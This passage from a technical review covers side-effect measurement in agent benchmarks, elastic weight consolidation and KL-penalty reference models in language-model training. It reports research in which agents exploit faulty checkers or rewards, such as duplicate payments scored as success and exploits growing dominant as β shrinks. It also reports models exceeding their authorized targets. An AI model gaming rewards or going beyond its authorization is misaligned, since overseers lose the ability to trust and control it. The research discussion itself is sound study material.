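This can avoid blaming an agent for events it didn't cause. If a colleague cancels a meeting during the run, the cancellation isn't in the agent's log, and SABENCH ignores it. Comparing states alone would attribute the cancellation to the agent, much as the starting-state baseline did with the eaten sushi. Pysklo and colleagues avoid this by giving each run a private copy of the data where nobody else acts. In a shared office calendar, a program would need some way to tell who made each change. LIMBO has no such method, so its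 ledger counts a duplicate against the agent even when the network delivered one request twice.

A permission also gives the agent no reason to undo its finished task, because an authorized change never counts as a deviation. It is less rigid than a general ban on irreversible change, since a user who asks for an omelette, for example, has authorized breaking the eggs. These advantages follow from the definitions, and none of the studies tests them against the older baselines.

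The main drawback is that somebody has to write the boundary for every task, and impact penalties were meant to make such a list unnecessary. This list is shorter because it names what may change instead of everything that must stay the same, but people don't always agree on it. Three people judged 106 writes for SABENCH, and on 28 of them no majority chose either "authorized" or "unauthorized". On the rest, the majority agreed with the benchmark 92% of the time. The overall rate of collateral damage also depends on the rule. It falls from 15.2% to 13.3% if the agent may make any further change to a record it was allowed to edit, and to 7.6% if only changes visible to outsiders count.

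Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, replace some task-specific boundaries with labels on tools. They label each tool by whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. General rules then apply to every task, such as getting the user's confirmation before any irreversible action. This takes less work than writing hundreds of boundaries, but a label on the "forward" tool doesn't help the agent tell which of Alice's two emails the user meant.

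When a request is ambiguous, SABENCH authorizes nothing until the agent has asked for clarification. The rule is sensible when a wrong guess could send an email to a stranger, but it depends on people agreeing about which requests are ambiguous. In a separate check, a majority of judges thought a question was necessary in only 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark classified as ambiguous.

Some effects never appear in the recorded data. Pysklo and colleagues treat notifications as irrelevant to their evaluation. An agent could move a meeting and then move it back, leaving the calendar unchanged, but everyone invited might have received two messages. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as irreversible because somebody has read it, even though the only change to the mailbox is an added message.

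In the same example, whether the reversed change counts depends on the measure. Comparing the data before and after finds no change, but SABENCH reads the log, so it would still record an unauthorized write. It counts the two moves as one write because they apply the same action to the same fields of the same meeting, so moving the meeting back doesn't change the number of violations. A repair that uses a different action, such as canceling an event the agent had wrongly created, adds a second violation. A penalty based on that count would therefore never encourage wanted offsetting, such as closing a door the agent had opened, and would sometimes discourage it. Li counts every duplicate, even if the agent later undid it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged", but also reports how many duplicates remain at the end. Reporting both numbers seems best, since the damage already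 done and the value of repairing it are separate questions.

### From tests to training

The studies of SABENCH, Agent-Diff and LIMBO use such comparisons only as tests. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, use a similar comparison to block unapproved changes. Before committing a step, their system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes the step would make and compares them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change they tried and allowed every correct run.

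*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both describe training agents on AppWorld, with the reward based on the checker's verdict. In the second paper, the reward is the fraction of tests that a run passes, so an agent would lose a tenth of its reward if an unwanted change made one test in ten fail. This crudely penalizes side effects, but only those that the tests detect. According to Abrich, an agent that sends the duplicate payment request would receive full reward under both methods.

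Kovalenko and Redchych built their tool labels for both training and testing. They found that training small models against verified bad actions did not improve on training with good examples alone. The models also learned to ask for confirmation, but this carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user edited files while the model was working, and the model was rewarded for not reverting those edits. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the later model remained good at preserving users' data but exceeded users' requests more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. Avoiding one kind of side effect evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will show restraint in general. In a separate test with difficult or impossible tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized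 target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

No published work seems to have used a full state difference as a penalty term during training. Abrich suggests doing so, citing the gridworld penalties. As a first experiment, Abrich proposes training one agent on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired ones, then counting the duplicates each produces.

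## Elastic weight consolidation and penalties on moving weights

For about a decade, researchers have used penalties on change when updating neural networks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Its experiments are small by current standards and now of historical interest, but a dispute about how to use EWC for more than two tasks closely resembles the dispute about baselines for agents.

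A model trained on contracts can lose its arithmetic, an example of catastrophic forgetting, because the two skills share some weights and the new data contain no sums to hold those weights in place. Mixing old examples into the new data prevents this, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that the developer must then store and replay more data with every task. EWC replaces the old data with each weight's old value and an estimate of how much the old task depends on that weight.

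### A spring for each weight

Call the old task A and the new one B. Write θ_i for the present value of weight *i*, and θ*_A,i for its value at the end of training on A. EWC minimizes

L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

where L_B is the loss on the new task and F_i is the importance of weight *i* to the old one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most. The baseline is the old checkpoint, and the deviation measure is a weighted squared distance.

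Suppose a model has two weights, both at 0 after task A. Task B has the loss ½Σ(θ_i − 1)², which is lowest when both weights are 1. With the penalty (λ/2)ΣF_iθ_i² added, the total is lowest where θ_i = 1/(1 + λF_i). If λ is 1 and F is (10, 0.1), the first weight moves only to about 0.09 and the second to about 0.91. If F is 1 for both, both move to 0.5.

The unweighted version is often called L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". The table compares the two penalties. Its estimate of the damage to the old task is ½ΣF_iθ_i², using the true importance values, 10 and 0.1, for F_i.

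| Penalty | Final weights | Loss on new task | Damage to old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 0 | 5.05 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| L2-SP, λ = 6.8 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

L2-SP can protect the old task as well as EWC does, but only by limiting changes to the second weight, which the old task hardly uses, and this worsens performance on the new task.

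### Estimating importance

F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's output probabilities respond to small changes in its weights:

F_i = E[ ( ∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i )² ]

To compute F_i, the developer takes an input *x* from the old task and calculates how fast the log probability of each possible answer *y* changes as the weight changes. The developer squares these rates, averages them using the model's own probabilities for the answers, and then averages over many inputs. If only that weight changes, by a small amount δ, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is about ½F_iδ². EWC is therefore an attempt to estimate a change in behavior from a change in weights.

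Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9, and raising a certain weight raises the log-odds of "yes" by the same amount. The log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" then change at rates of 0.1 and −0.9, so F is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses only the correct answer in the training data. If that is "yes", the shortcut gives 0.01, a ninth of the true value, and this fraction shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

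The original paper didn't explain in detail how to compute F, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found several versions in use. Popular software libraries add up the rates over a batch of examples before squaring the sum, so rates of +3 and −3 cancel and the weight looks unimportant. Van de Ven compared five versions, running each 30 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, split into five tasks of two classes each.

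| How the developer computes F | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 69.5% |
| Exactly, on all the old data | 84.9% |
| Exactly, on 500 old examples | 84.6% |
| With one answer sampled from the model | 83.8% |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.3% |
| Empirical Fisher, added up in batches | 83.4% |

Having a penalty at all matters much more here than computing F well. On an easier test with handwritten digits, every version reached about 99%, compared with 85.4% without a penalty. However, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so a developer can't safely copy λ from another paper.

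### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in a new fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but required different solutions. In the main comparison, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on one task at a time, going through each task's data 20 times and never reusing it.

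Without a penalty, the network's performance on the first task fell once it started training on the second. An unweighted penalty slowed the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly, as in the third row of the two-weight table. EWC slowed the forgetting and still let the network learn the second task. Earlier methods had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles, whereas EWC handled a longer sequence with only modest growth in errors.

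The second test used sets of ten Atari games, drawn from 19 that a network could learn to play at human level when trained on each alone. The agents switched between games and returned to each several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues capped the score for each game at 1, the human level, so the maximum total was 10. Agents without EWC never learned to play more than one game, and their total stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned several games, but ten separate networks would have scored higher. The agents also had some game-specific weights and a separate short-term memory for each game, so the penalty wasn't their only protection against forgetting.

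To find out why EWC fell short, the researchers added random noise to the weights of an agent trained on the game Breakout. Noise concentrated on weights with low F did less harm than noise spread evenly, so F does carry information about importance. They then restricted the noise to changes that, according to F, should have had no effect, but it did as much harm as the noise concentrated on low-F weights. The researchers concluded that EWC overstates the certainty that certain weights don't matter.

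Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper, under the same title, and confirmed its main result on shuffled and rotated digits. EWC significantly reduced forgetting compared with plain training, but the network learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

### Distance in weights and distance in behavior

If a network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, with both weights at 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves every output the same but moves the weights by a squared distance of about 82. Changing only *a* to 0 moves them by a squared distance of 1 but makes every output 0. L2-SP therefore penalizes the harmless change about 82 times as much as the one that destroys the network. The penalty on changed cells in SafeLife had a similar fault, since it was as large for moving a crate as for destroying a pattern.

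Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that because many settings of the weights perform equally well, there is probably a good solution to the new task near the old weights. This is a reason to search nearby, but a nearby solution may still be unsafe.

The importance values only partly solve the problem, because EWC keeps one number per weight and ignores how weights act together. In the small network, *a* and *b* are equally important at the start. Raising *a* by 0.01 and lowering *b* by 0.01 changes the product to 0.9999, while raising both by 0.01 changes it to 1.0201, but EWC gives both changes the same penalty. The error can grow with the number of weights. If 1,000 equally important weights affect an output in the same direction and all move by the same small amount, the squared effect is 1,000 times as large as the sum that EWC computes.

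F also describes only the region near the old weights. A weight that feeds an inactive unit has no effect at first, but may have one once other weights have moved. This could partly explain why the noise was harmful in the Breakout test.

Learning without Forgetting, a method by Li and Hoiem, compares the model's outputs instead of its weights. Before training, the developer runs the old model on the *new* task's inputs and records its probabilities. Training then penalizes the model for departing from them. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), which uses the method as a comparison for language models, softens the probabilities with a "temperature" of 2. This turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25, so less likely answers count for more.

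The method needs neither old data nor importance estimates, and it wouldn't penalize the harmless change to 10 and 0.1. But it uses only the new inputs. After training on contracts, the model should still respond to contracts roughly as before, even though the developer wanted those responses to change, and nothing directly protects its arithmetic. EWC can protect arithmetic if the developer has arithmetic examples from which to compute F, but it only approximates how a change in weights will affect the answers. Where the old data are available, comparing outputs on those data seems better than either method. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning also mostly penalize changes in outputs.

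### A model at rest

For a stored model, an old checkpoint is both a starting-state baseline and an inaction baseline, because the weights don't change unless someone trains the model. The two baselines coincided in the Box world for the same reason. Interference requires some other change to block, and a stored network has none. This is an inference from the definitions.

The two baselines give different results once several teams update the same model. Suppose a medical team corrects a wrong dosage, which moves one weight from 0 to 1, and merges the correction into the shared model. A contract team then trains the merged model but keeps its penalty anchored to the original checkpoint. If the loss on the contract data doesn't depend on that weight and the weight's F isn't zero, only the penalty changes it. Given enough steps, training returns the weight to 0 however small λ is, which restores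 the wrong dosage.

This is interference, because the penalty counts a colleague's correction as drift. The contract team can avoid it by anchoring the penalty to the merged model, which is the model that would exist if the team had done nothing. This is easier than computing an inaction baseline for an agent, because the team can load the merged model from a file. But if the teams train in parallel and merge only at the end, neither has that file during training.

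A stored model can also become wrong while its weights stay the same. A model that names a country's head of government correctly in January may be wrong after a June election. A penalty on changes to weights or outputs then favors keeping the outdated answer, and the developer has to outweigh the penalty with new data or leave that question out of the comparison with the stored model.

### Where to put the anchor for a third task

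When training on a third task, C, the developer has two old checkpoints, from the ends of tasks A and B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping the weights close to both, with a separate penalty for each. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, objected that this counts task A twice. The network learned B under a penalty for moving away from A's weights, so the weights at the end of B already reflect A. A second penalty around A's old weights pulls the network back toward A and favors earlier tasks.

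The effect occurs even with a single weight. Let task A have the loss ½θ² and task B the loss ½(θ − 3)², so that F is 1 for both, and let λ be 1. After task A, the weight is at 0. Training on B with the EWC penalty moves it to 1.5, which minimizes the sum of the two losses. Now suppose that task C doesn't depend on this weight. With one penalty anchored at 0 and another at 1.5, the total penalty is lowest at 0.75, so training on C moves the weight there and raises the loss on B from 1.13 to 2.53.

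Huszár derives a single penalty, anchored at the most recent weights, in which each weight's importance is the sum of its importance to all earlier tasks. In the example, the anchor is at 1.5 with a total importance of 2. This reproduces the combined loss of A and B exactly, apart from a constant, so the weight stays at 1.5. Huszár also shows how to keep separate penalties without the bias by correcting the positions of their anchors. The second anchor is then at 3, the value the weight would have reached by training on B alone, and the two penalties balance at 1.5. This version takes more storage, but it lets a developer return to an old dataset by dropping that dataset's penalty and training on it again.

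*PNAS*, which had published EWC, printed a version of Huszár's note in 2018. It also published a reply from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who defended their penalty as empirically valid. Experiments can't easily settle the dispute because, as Huszár had already conceded, a developer can offset the bias by giving later tasks a larger λ. The bias may therefore never show up in a test where the developer tunes λ for each task.

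Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), three of whom had co-written the original paper, took a position between the two in *Progress & Compress*. They noted that Huszár had reported no experiments and that the effect of moving the anchor was unclear for real networks. They worried mainly that the network would remember older tasks less well, because no penalty would hold it near the weights it had when it learned them, and they demonstrated this effect. Adding up old importance values is also only an approximation, since F depends on the weights, and recomputing every F at the new weights would take too much computation.

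They adopted a single moving anchor anyway, because its storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. Their version, online EWC, also multiplies the old importance values by a factor γ below 1 whenever a new task arrives. With γ at 0.9, a task keeps about 35% of its original influence after ten more tasks. Schwarz and colleagues consider this desirable, because a fixed-size network eventually has to forget something and it is better to forget gradually.

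Huszár seems to be right about the derivation, and the example with one weight shows that the bias is real. But the example is exact only because its losses are parabolas. In a real network, the approximation gets worse as the weights move, and the extra pull toward the first checkpoint may sometimes offset this error by accident. Both versions remained in use. *Three types of incremental learning* adds a separate penalty for each earlier task, while van de Ven's comparison and *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) use or describe a single moving penalty.

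Separate anchors resemble a fixed baseline. Huszár's anchor resembles the stepwise baseline because each completed change becomes part of the default, but the anchor moves only after a whole task, while the stepwise baseline moves after every action. If the anchor moved after every training step, it would only discourage large steps, and the model could still drift any distance through small ones. Krakovna's suggestion to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward is closer to Huszár's anchor, because a reward also marks a finished piece of work.

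The parallel, which is an inference, extends to offsetting. Moving the weight from 1.5 back to 0.75 undoes half of what the network had learned for task B, much as the inaction baseline makes an agent put the rescued vase back on the belt. A moving anchor prevents this, but it also leaves the damage from earlier updates unpenalized. If each of ten updates removes 1% of the model's remaining skill at task A, no single comparison shows a loss of more than 1%, but the total loss is almost 10%. Huszár's anchor has one advantage over the stepwise baseline, which is that it carries the old importance values forward. The weights that mattered for A therefore stay hard to move, even though they have shifted slightly from the values they had after training on A.

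### Penalties on large language models

EWC remains a standard comparison in research on forgetting. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* uses it as one of its baselines, with a penalty coefficient of 0.5 and the preceding task's weights as the anchor.

EWC is awkward to use on large models. For a model with 7 billion weights, it has to store 14 billion extra numbers, and separate anchors for ten tasks would take 140 billion. Computing F exactly requires a gradient for every possible answer, which is easy when the answers are ten digits but hardly feasible when the model chooses each word from a vocabulary of 100,000. Developers would have to sample answers or use the empirical Fisher, which did slightly worse in van de Ven's harder test. They also need data that represent the old behavior, and a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model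 usually doesn't have the original training data.

Some newer methods penalize or restrict movement in groups of directions rather than weight by weight, which could help when weights act together. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) traces much of the damage to the early attention heads and the middle-to-late feed-forward layers, and proposes a regularizer that works on a subspace of the weights. The paper reports good retention of earlier abilities, but its figure of 94.2% is a best case and therefore weak evidence of typical performance. Similar tasks are probably easier to protect. A 2026 review, *Sustainable Federated Continual Learning for environmental monitoring*, cites a comparison in which weight penalties broke down as tasks became less alike.

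It is also unclear how much forgetting there is to prevent. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured forgetting in nearly 30 combinations of model and training method by counting the questions that each model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, corrected for lucky guesses. Ordinary instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, much milder than earlier research had suggested. There was more forgetting on questions about culture and general knowledge, and less in larger models. Merging models, which some developers use as a remedy, didn't reliably help.

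Narrow updates can do more damage. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, researchers taught four models false facts, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They froze the original weights, trained only a small set of added ones, and mixed in hundreds of unrelated questions to protect other knowledge. Even so, the models got wrong about 36% of the connected facts they had previously answered correctly. The smallest model was the most resistant, the reverse of what Harmon and colleagues found for ordinary training.

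The same researchers reduced the damage by holding the model to its original behavior on a small set of popular facts, those whose answers appear in many other facts. This worked better than choosing facts without regard to popularity or by their similarity to the update. The method resembles Learning without Forgetting, but it uses inputs chosen for their vulnerability instead of the new task's inputs. For language models, this looks more promising than a better formula for distance between weights, although the developer again has to decide which behavior to check.

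## Fixed and moving reference models in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a language model for whole answers. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward, based on how much the outputs of the model in training differ from those of a frozen reference model. The reference is usually the model the run started from, but according to the RLHF Book it can also be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. Elastic weight consolidation involves the same choice, since its anchor can stay at the first checkpoint or move to the latest one.

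### Token by token

For each prompt, the model in training writes an answer. The reference model then assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, given the tokens before it. For each token, the developer subtracts the logarithm of the reference model's probability from the logarithm of the probability given by the model in training, then adds up the differences.

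Suppose an answer has three tokens. The new model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.3. The differences are 0.22, 0 and 1.10, so the total is 1.32, most of it from the token that the new model has made three times as likely. The total for a single answer can be negative, but its average over all the answers the new model might write is the KL divergence, which can't be. Writing π for the new model and π_ref for the reference, training maximizes

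average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β is the penalty weight. At a β of 0.05, which Chen, Razin and colleagues used in *Retaining by Doing* (2026), the three-token answer costs about 0.07 points, and a correct answer earns 1.

The penalty is calculated on answers the new model writes, so it is large when the new model writes something the reference would almost never have written, and small when the new model merely stops writing something the reference wrote. For example, the divergence is 0.69 if the new model uses only one of two styles that the reference used equally often, and 13.8 if it always gives an answer that the reference gave one time in a million.

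### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer *y*, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call this policy π\*, the objective equals β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*). Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero when π equals π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* maximizes the objective. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) gives the equivalent result for decisions with several steps, where the long-run value of an action replaces the reward, and notes that the maximizer is unique.

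A small change in β can determine whether an exploit stays rare or becomes the usual answer. If one answer earns one point more than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other by exp(1/β). Suppose one answer exploits a fault in the reward and earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and the reference model gives the exploit one time in a million. With β at 0.1, the exploit's probability rises to about 2%. With β at 0.05, it rises to 99.8%.

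### Old skills and flawed rewards

Developers use the penalty to stop the model from exploiting a flawed reward, for instance by padding its answers because the reward model gives long ones higher scores. They also use it to limit collateral change, such as a loss of arithmetic ability during training on contracts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes the penalty as a heuristic for stabilizing training and preventing reward hacking, and says practitioners later found that it also reduced forgetting.

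A penalty on the training prompts suits the first purpose, because those are the prompts on which the model could exploit the reward. It is less suited to the second. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, point out that forgetting depends on how the model's behavior changes on *earlier* tasks, and that a divergence measured on the new task tells you about this only if the tasks are similar. They prove that the loss of average reward on an old task is at most

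B · √( H·D/2 )

where B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With B at 1, H at 100 and D at 0.0002, the model can lose at most 0.1. With answers of 10,000 tokens, the same D allows a loss of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is more useful for showing where to measure the divergence than for certifying a model that writes long answers.

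### When the new model becomes the reference

Suppose a developer trains a model to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and the same β. The second round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) again, so after *k* rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( k·r(y)/β )

When each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model, k rounds with a penalty weight of β produce the same policy as a single round with a weight of β/k. For example, five rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.2.

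Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The original model gives the rewarded answer with probability 0.10.

| Rounds at β = 1 | Probability of the rewarded answer | KL from the previous model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
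| 4 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 1.96 |

Each round looks moderate, and the five penalties add up to only 0.42, but the final model is 1.96 away from the original, and no round's penalty covers that full distance. If the developer had kept the original reference, the final model would have scored 0.94 − 1.96 = −1.02, worse than the untrained model's 0.10. The best policy under the fixed reference stays at 0.23 however long training continues.

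The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that the network can represent it. In practice, training usually stops earlier, so the model would drift less per round, but the penalty still wouldn't measure the total drift.

Whether this matters depends on the reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative proportions through any number of rounds. If the reward is correct, repeated resets lead toward a model that gives only the best answers, in the original model's proportions. If the reward has a fault, resets remove the protection against it. In the earlier example, with β = 0.1, the exploit reaches 2% after one round and 99.8% after a reset and a second round.

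### Drift and offsetting

Resetting the reference resembles the stepwise inaction baseline for the same reason that a moving anchor does in elastic weight consolidation. A model that develops a bad habit in round one incurs no penalty for keeping it in round two. The comparisons with agents here are again inferences from the definitions.

A fixed reference has the opposite fault, because it can undo earlier training. Suppose the first round teaches a model to cite its sources, raising the probability of an answer with citations from 0.10 to 0.23. The second round uses the same prompts but rewards only politeness, and the answers with and without citations are equally polite. If the penalty still refers to the original model, the best policy gives the cited answer with probability 0.10 again, so the penalty has offset the first round's effect. If the penalty refers to the first round's model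 instead, the probability stays at 0.23.

The developer could also keep the original reference model and use both rewards in the second round. This is similar to Krakovna and colleagues' suggestion to reward an agent in every state where its task is finished. With this approach, the developer has to keep a reward for everything they have deliberately trained the model to do.

Developers who still have the original checkpoint can also use a recent reference in the penalty and separately measure the distance from the original. They would then be able to see the last column of the table, but not which part of the drift they wanted.

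### Methods that move the reference on purpose

The main reason to move the reference is that a fixed one eventually stops the model from learning. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, but it still compares the new model with a reference. TR-DPO, a variant published in 2024, updates that reference during training, either by blending in some of the new weights or by replacing it at intervals. Its developers reported better answers than with a fixed reference. ProRL, a 2025 training recipe from NVIDIA, keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model when progress stalls. Its developers continued training for more than 2,000 steps and reported large gains in math, coding and logic puzzles. The gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because the developers also used a wide range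 of tasks and other techniques for stable training.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested different update schedules more directly, although they updated a teacher and not the reference in a KL penalty. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that is given extra information, such as a correct solution, and the model is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every token. They trained on math and averaged the scores on five benchmarks.

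| How the teacher changes | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 67.4 |
| Never | 71.9 |
| Moves 5% of the way to the new model at every step | 65.3 |
| Moves 40% of the way every 10 steps | 71.8 |
| Becomes the new model every 10 steps | 72.9 |

Moving the teacher 5% at each step covers about the same distance in ten steps as a single move of 40%, yet it left the model worse than before training. Wang and colleagues conclude that a teacher should be recent but stay fixed between updates. This result may not apply to penalties, because a teacher pulls the model toward new behavior while a reference keeps it close to its old behavior. Periodic replacement also beat a frozen teacher by only about one point.

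### Recipes without a penalty

Some recent recipes have no reference model. Luo and colleagues report that two of them, DAPO and GSPO, drop the KL term so that the model can learn more. This makes most sense when a program can check the answers, because the model is then less likely to exploit a learned reward model. A checker can still have faults, as the duplicate payment requests in AppWorld showed, and without a KL penalty nothing in the objective discourages the model from exploiting those faults.

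Dropping the penalty often seems to cause little loss of old skills. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, a common algorithm that has the model write several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Setting the penalty's weight, β, to 0 instead of 0.05 made little difference to learning or forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

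Luo and colleagues trained models that handle images and text on five tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They conclude that the usual penalty slows learning without reliably reducing forgetting. Their results for the 4-billion-weight model favor the penalty more than this conclusion suggests. With the penalty, the model averaged 58.7% on each task right after learning it and 52.2% on all five at the end, compared with 59.3% and 48.5% without it. The benefit was not consistent across the three model sizes.

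The penalty is also unreliable in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate answers or documents that someone else wrote. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) trained models on invented news articles, with β at 0.1. With the penalty, the math score of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model fell only from 37 to 36, compared with 24 without it. The 7-billion-weight version's score fell from 50 to 28 with the penalty and to 24 without it.

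### RL's Razor

If removing the penalty makes so little difference, something else must be limiting the damage. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each language task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on unrelated benchmarks. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their old skills as they improved at the new task, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting for the same improvement.

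To find out why, the researchers used a small image classifier that they could train to completion hundreds of times. They first trained it to recognize digits and clothing. They then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Many different policies get a perfect score on this task. Suppose the classifier gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04. It can reach a perfect score by raising every even label to 0.20, at a divergence of 0.22 from the original, or by putting all the probability on "0", at a divergence of 1.83.

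The divergence from the original model to the new one, measured on the *new* task, was the best predictor of forgetting. Its R² was 0.96, meaning that a fitted curve accounted for 96% of the variation. The divergence in the reverse direction, which the usual penalty measures, reached 0.93. Distance between weights reached at most 0.58, even when adjusted for importance as in elastic weight consolidation.

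The R² of 0.96 applies only to the small classifier. For the language models, R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value to noise in estimating divergence and accuracy. Lambert quotes 0.96 in the RLHF Book without saying where it comes from, which makes the result look stronger for language models than it is.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning being on-policy, which means the model learns from answers it has just written. Training can only reinforce answers the model already gives fairly often, so it tends to find a solution close to where the model started. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model toward whatever the examples contain, even if they are very different from its own answers. On the science task, models trained with the two on-policy methods drifted less than those trained with the two methods that used fixed data, whether or not the method also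 learned from wrong answers.

In a further test, the researchers calculated the perfect-scoring labels closest to the original model's outputs and used them for supervised training of the classifier. The classifier forgot even less than it had with reinforcement learning, which is the strongest evidence that drift matters more than the algorithm.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about which method causes less forgetting, but found a weaker connection between forgetting and divergence. They trained four models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested them on the other tasks, on harder math and on two safety benchmarks. In the arithmetic game, an 8-billion-weight Llama model gained 60 points with GRPO and lost nothing elsewhere, while with supervised fine-tuning it gained 26 points and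 lost 36 elsewhere.

Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. Squaring it gives an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit, meaning the line would explain 27% of the variation. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and usually little forgetting. The irregularities appear among the supervised models, as these results for the smallest Llama model show.

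| Task and source of the training answers | Divergence | Average loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, the original model's own answers | 39 | 34.6 points |
| General knowledge, a larger model's answers | 48 | 28.9 points |
| Instruction following, a larger model's answers | 61 | 26.2 points |
| Arithmetic game, a larger model's answers | 1,255 | 24.2 points |

Differences in study design explain part of the disagreement. Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve to many runs that differed mainly in method and settings, and the 0.96 comes from one network on one pair of tasks. Chen and colleagues pooled different models and tasks, and estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. The arithmetic game produced about twenty times the divergence of instruction following for a similar loss, and that spread would weaken a pooled correlation even if the relationship were regular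 within each task. However, the spread between tasks can't explain the two general-knowledge rows, where the model that moved further forgot less. Divergence on the new task seems useful for comparing training runs on the same task, but a developer couldn't set one safe limit on it for every task.

Chen and colleagues also found that on-policy data doesn't have to be completely fresh. When the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it learned the new task as well as it did with ordinary supervised training, and it forgot little or nothing. This takes less compute than generating answers at every step. Supervised training on the original model's own correct answers, however, still caused severe forgetting. In a simplified simulation, even reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new behavior was far enough from anything the model already did.

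### Tests in 2026

Some later work supports the link between drift and damage. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning moved a small math model furthest from its starting point and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO caused little drift or forgetting. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports training runs on school math problems with a wide range of settings. Helpfulness and safety scores fell as divergence grew, with a consistent drop in helpfulness at around 0.3 per token. Larger models lost less at the same divergence.

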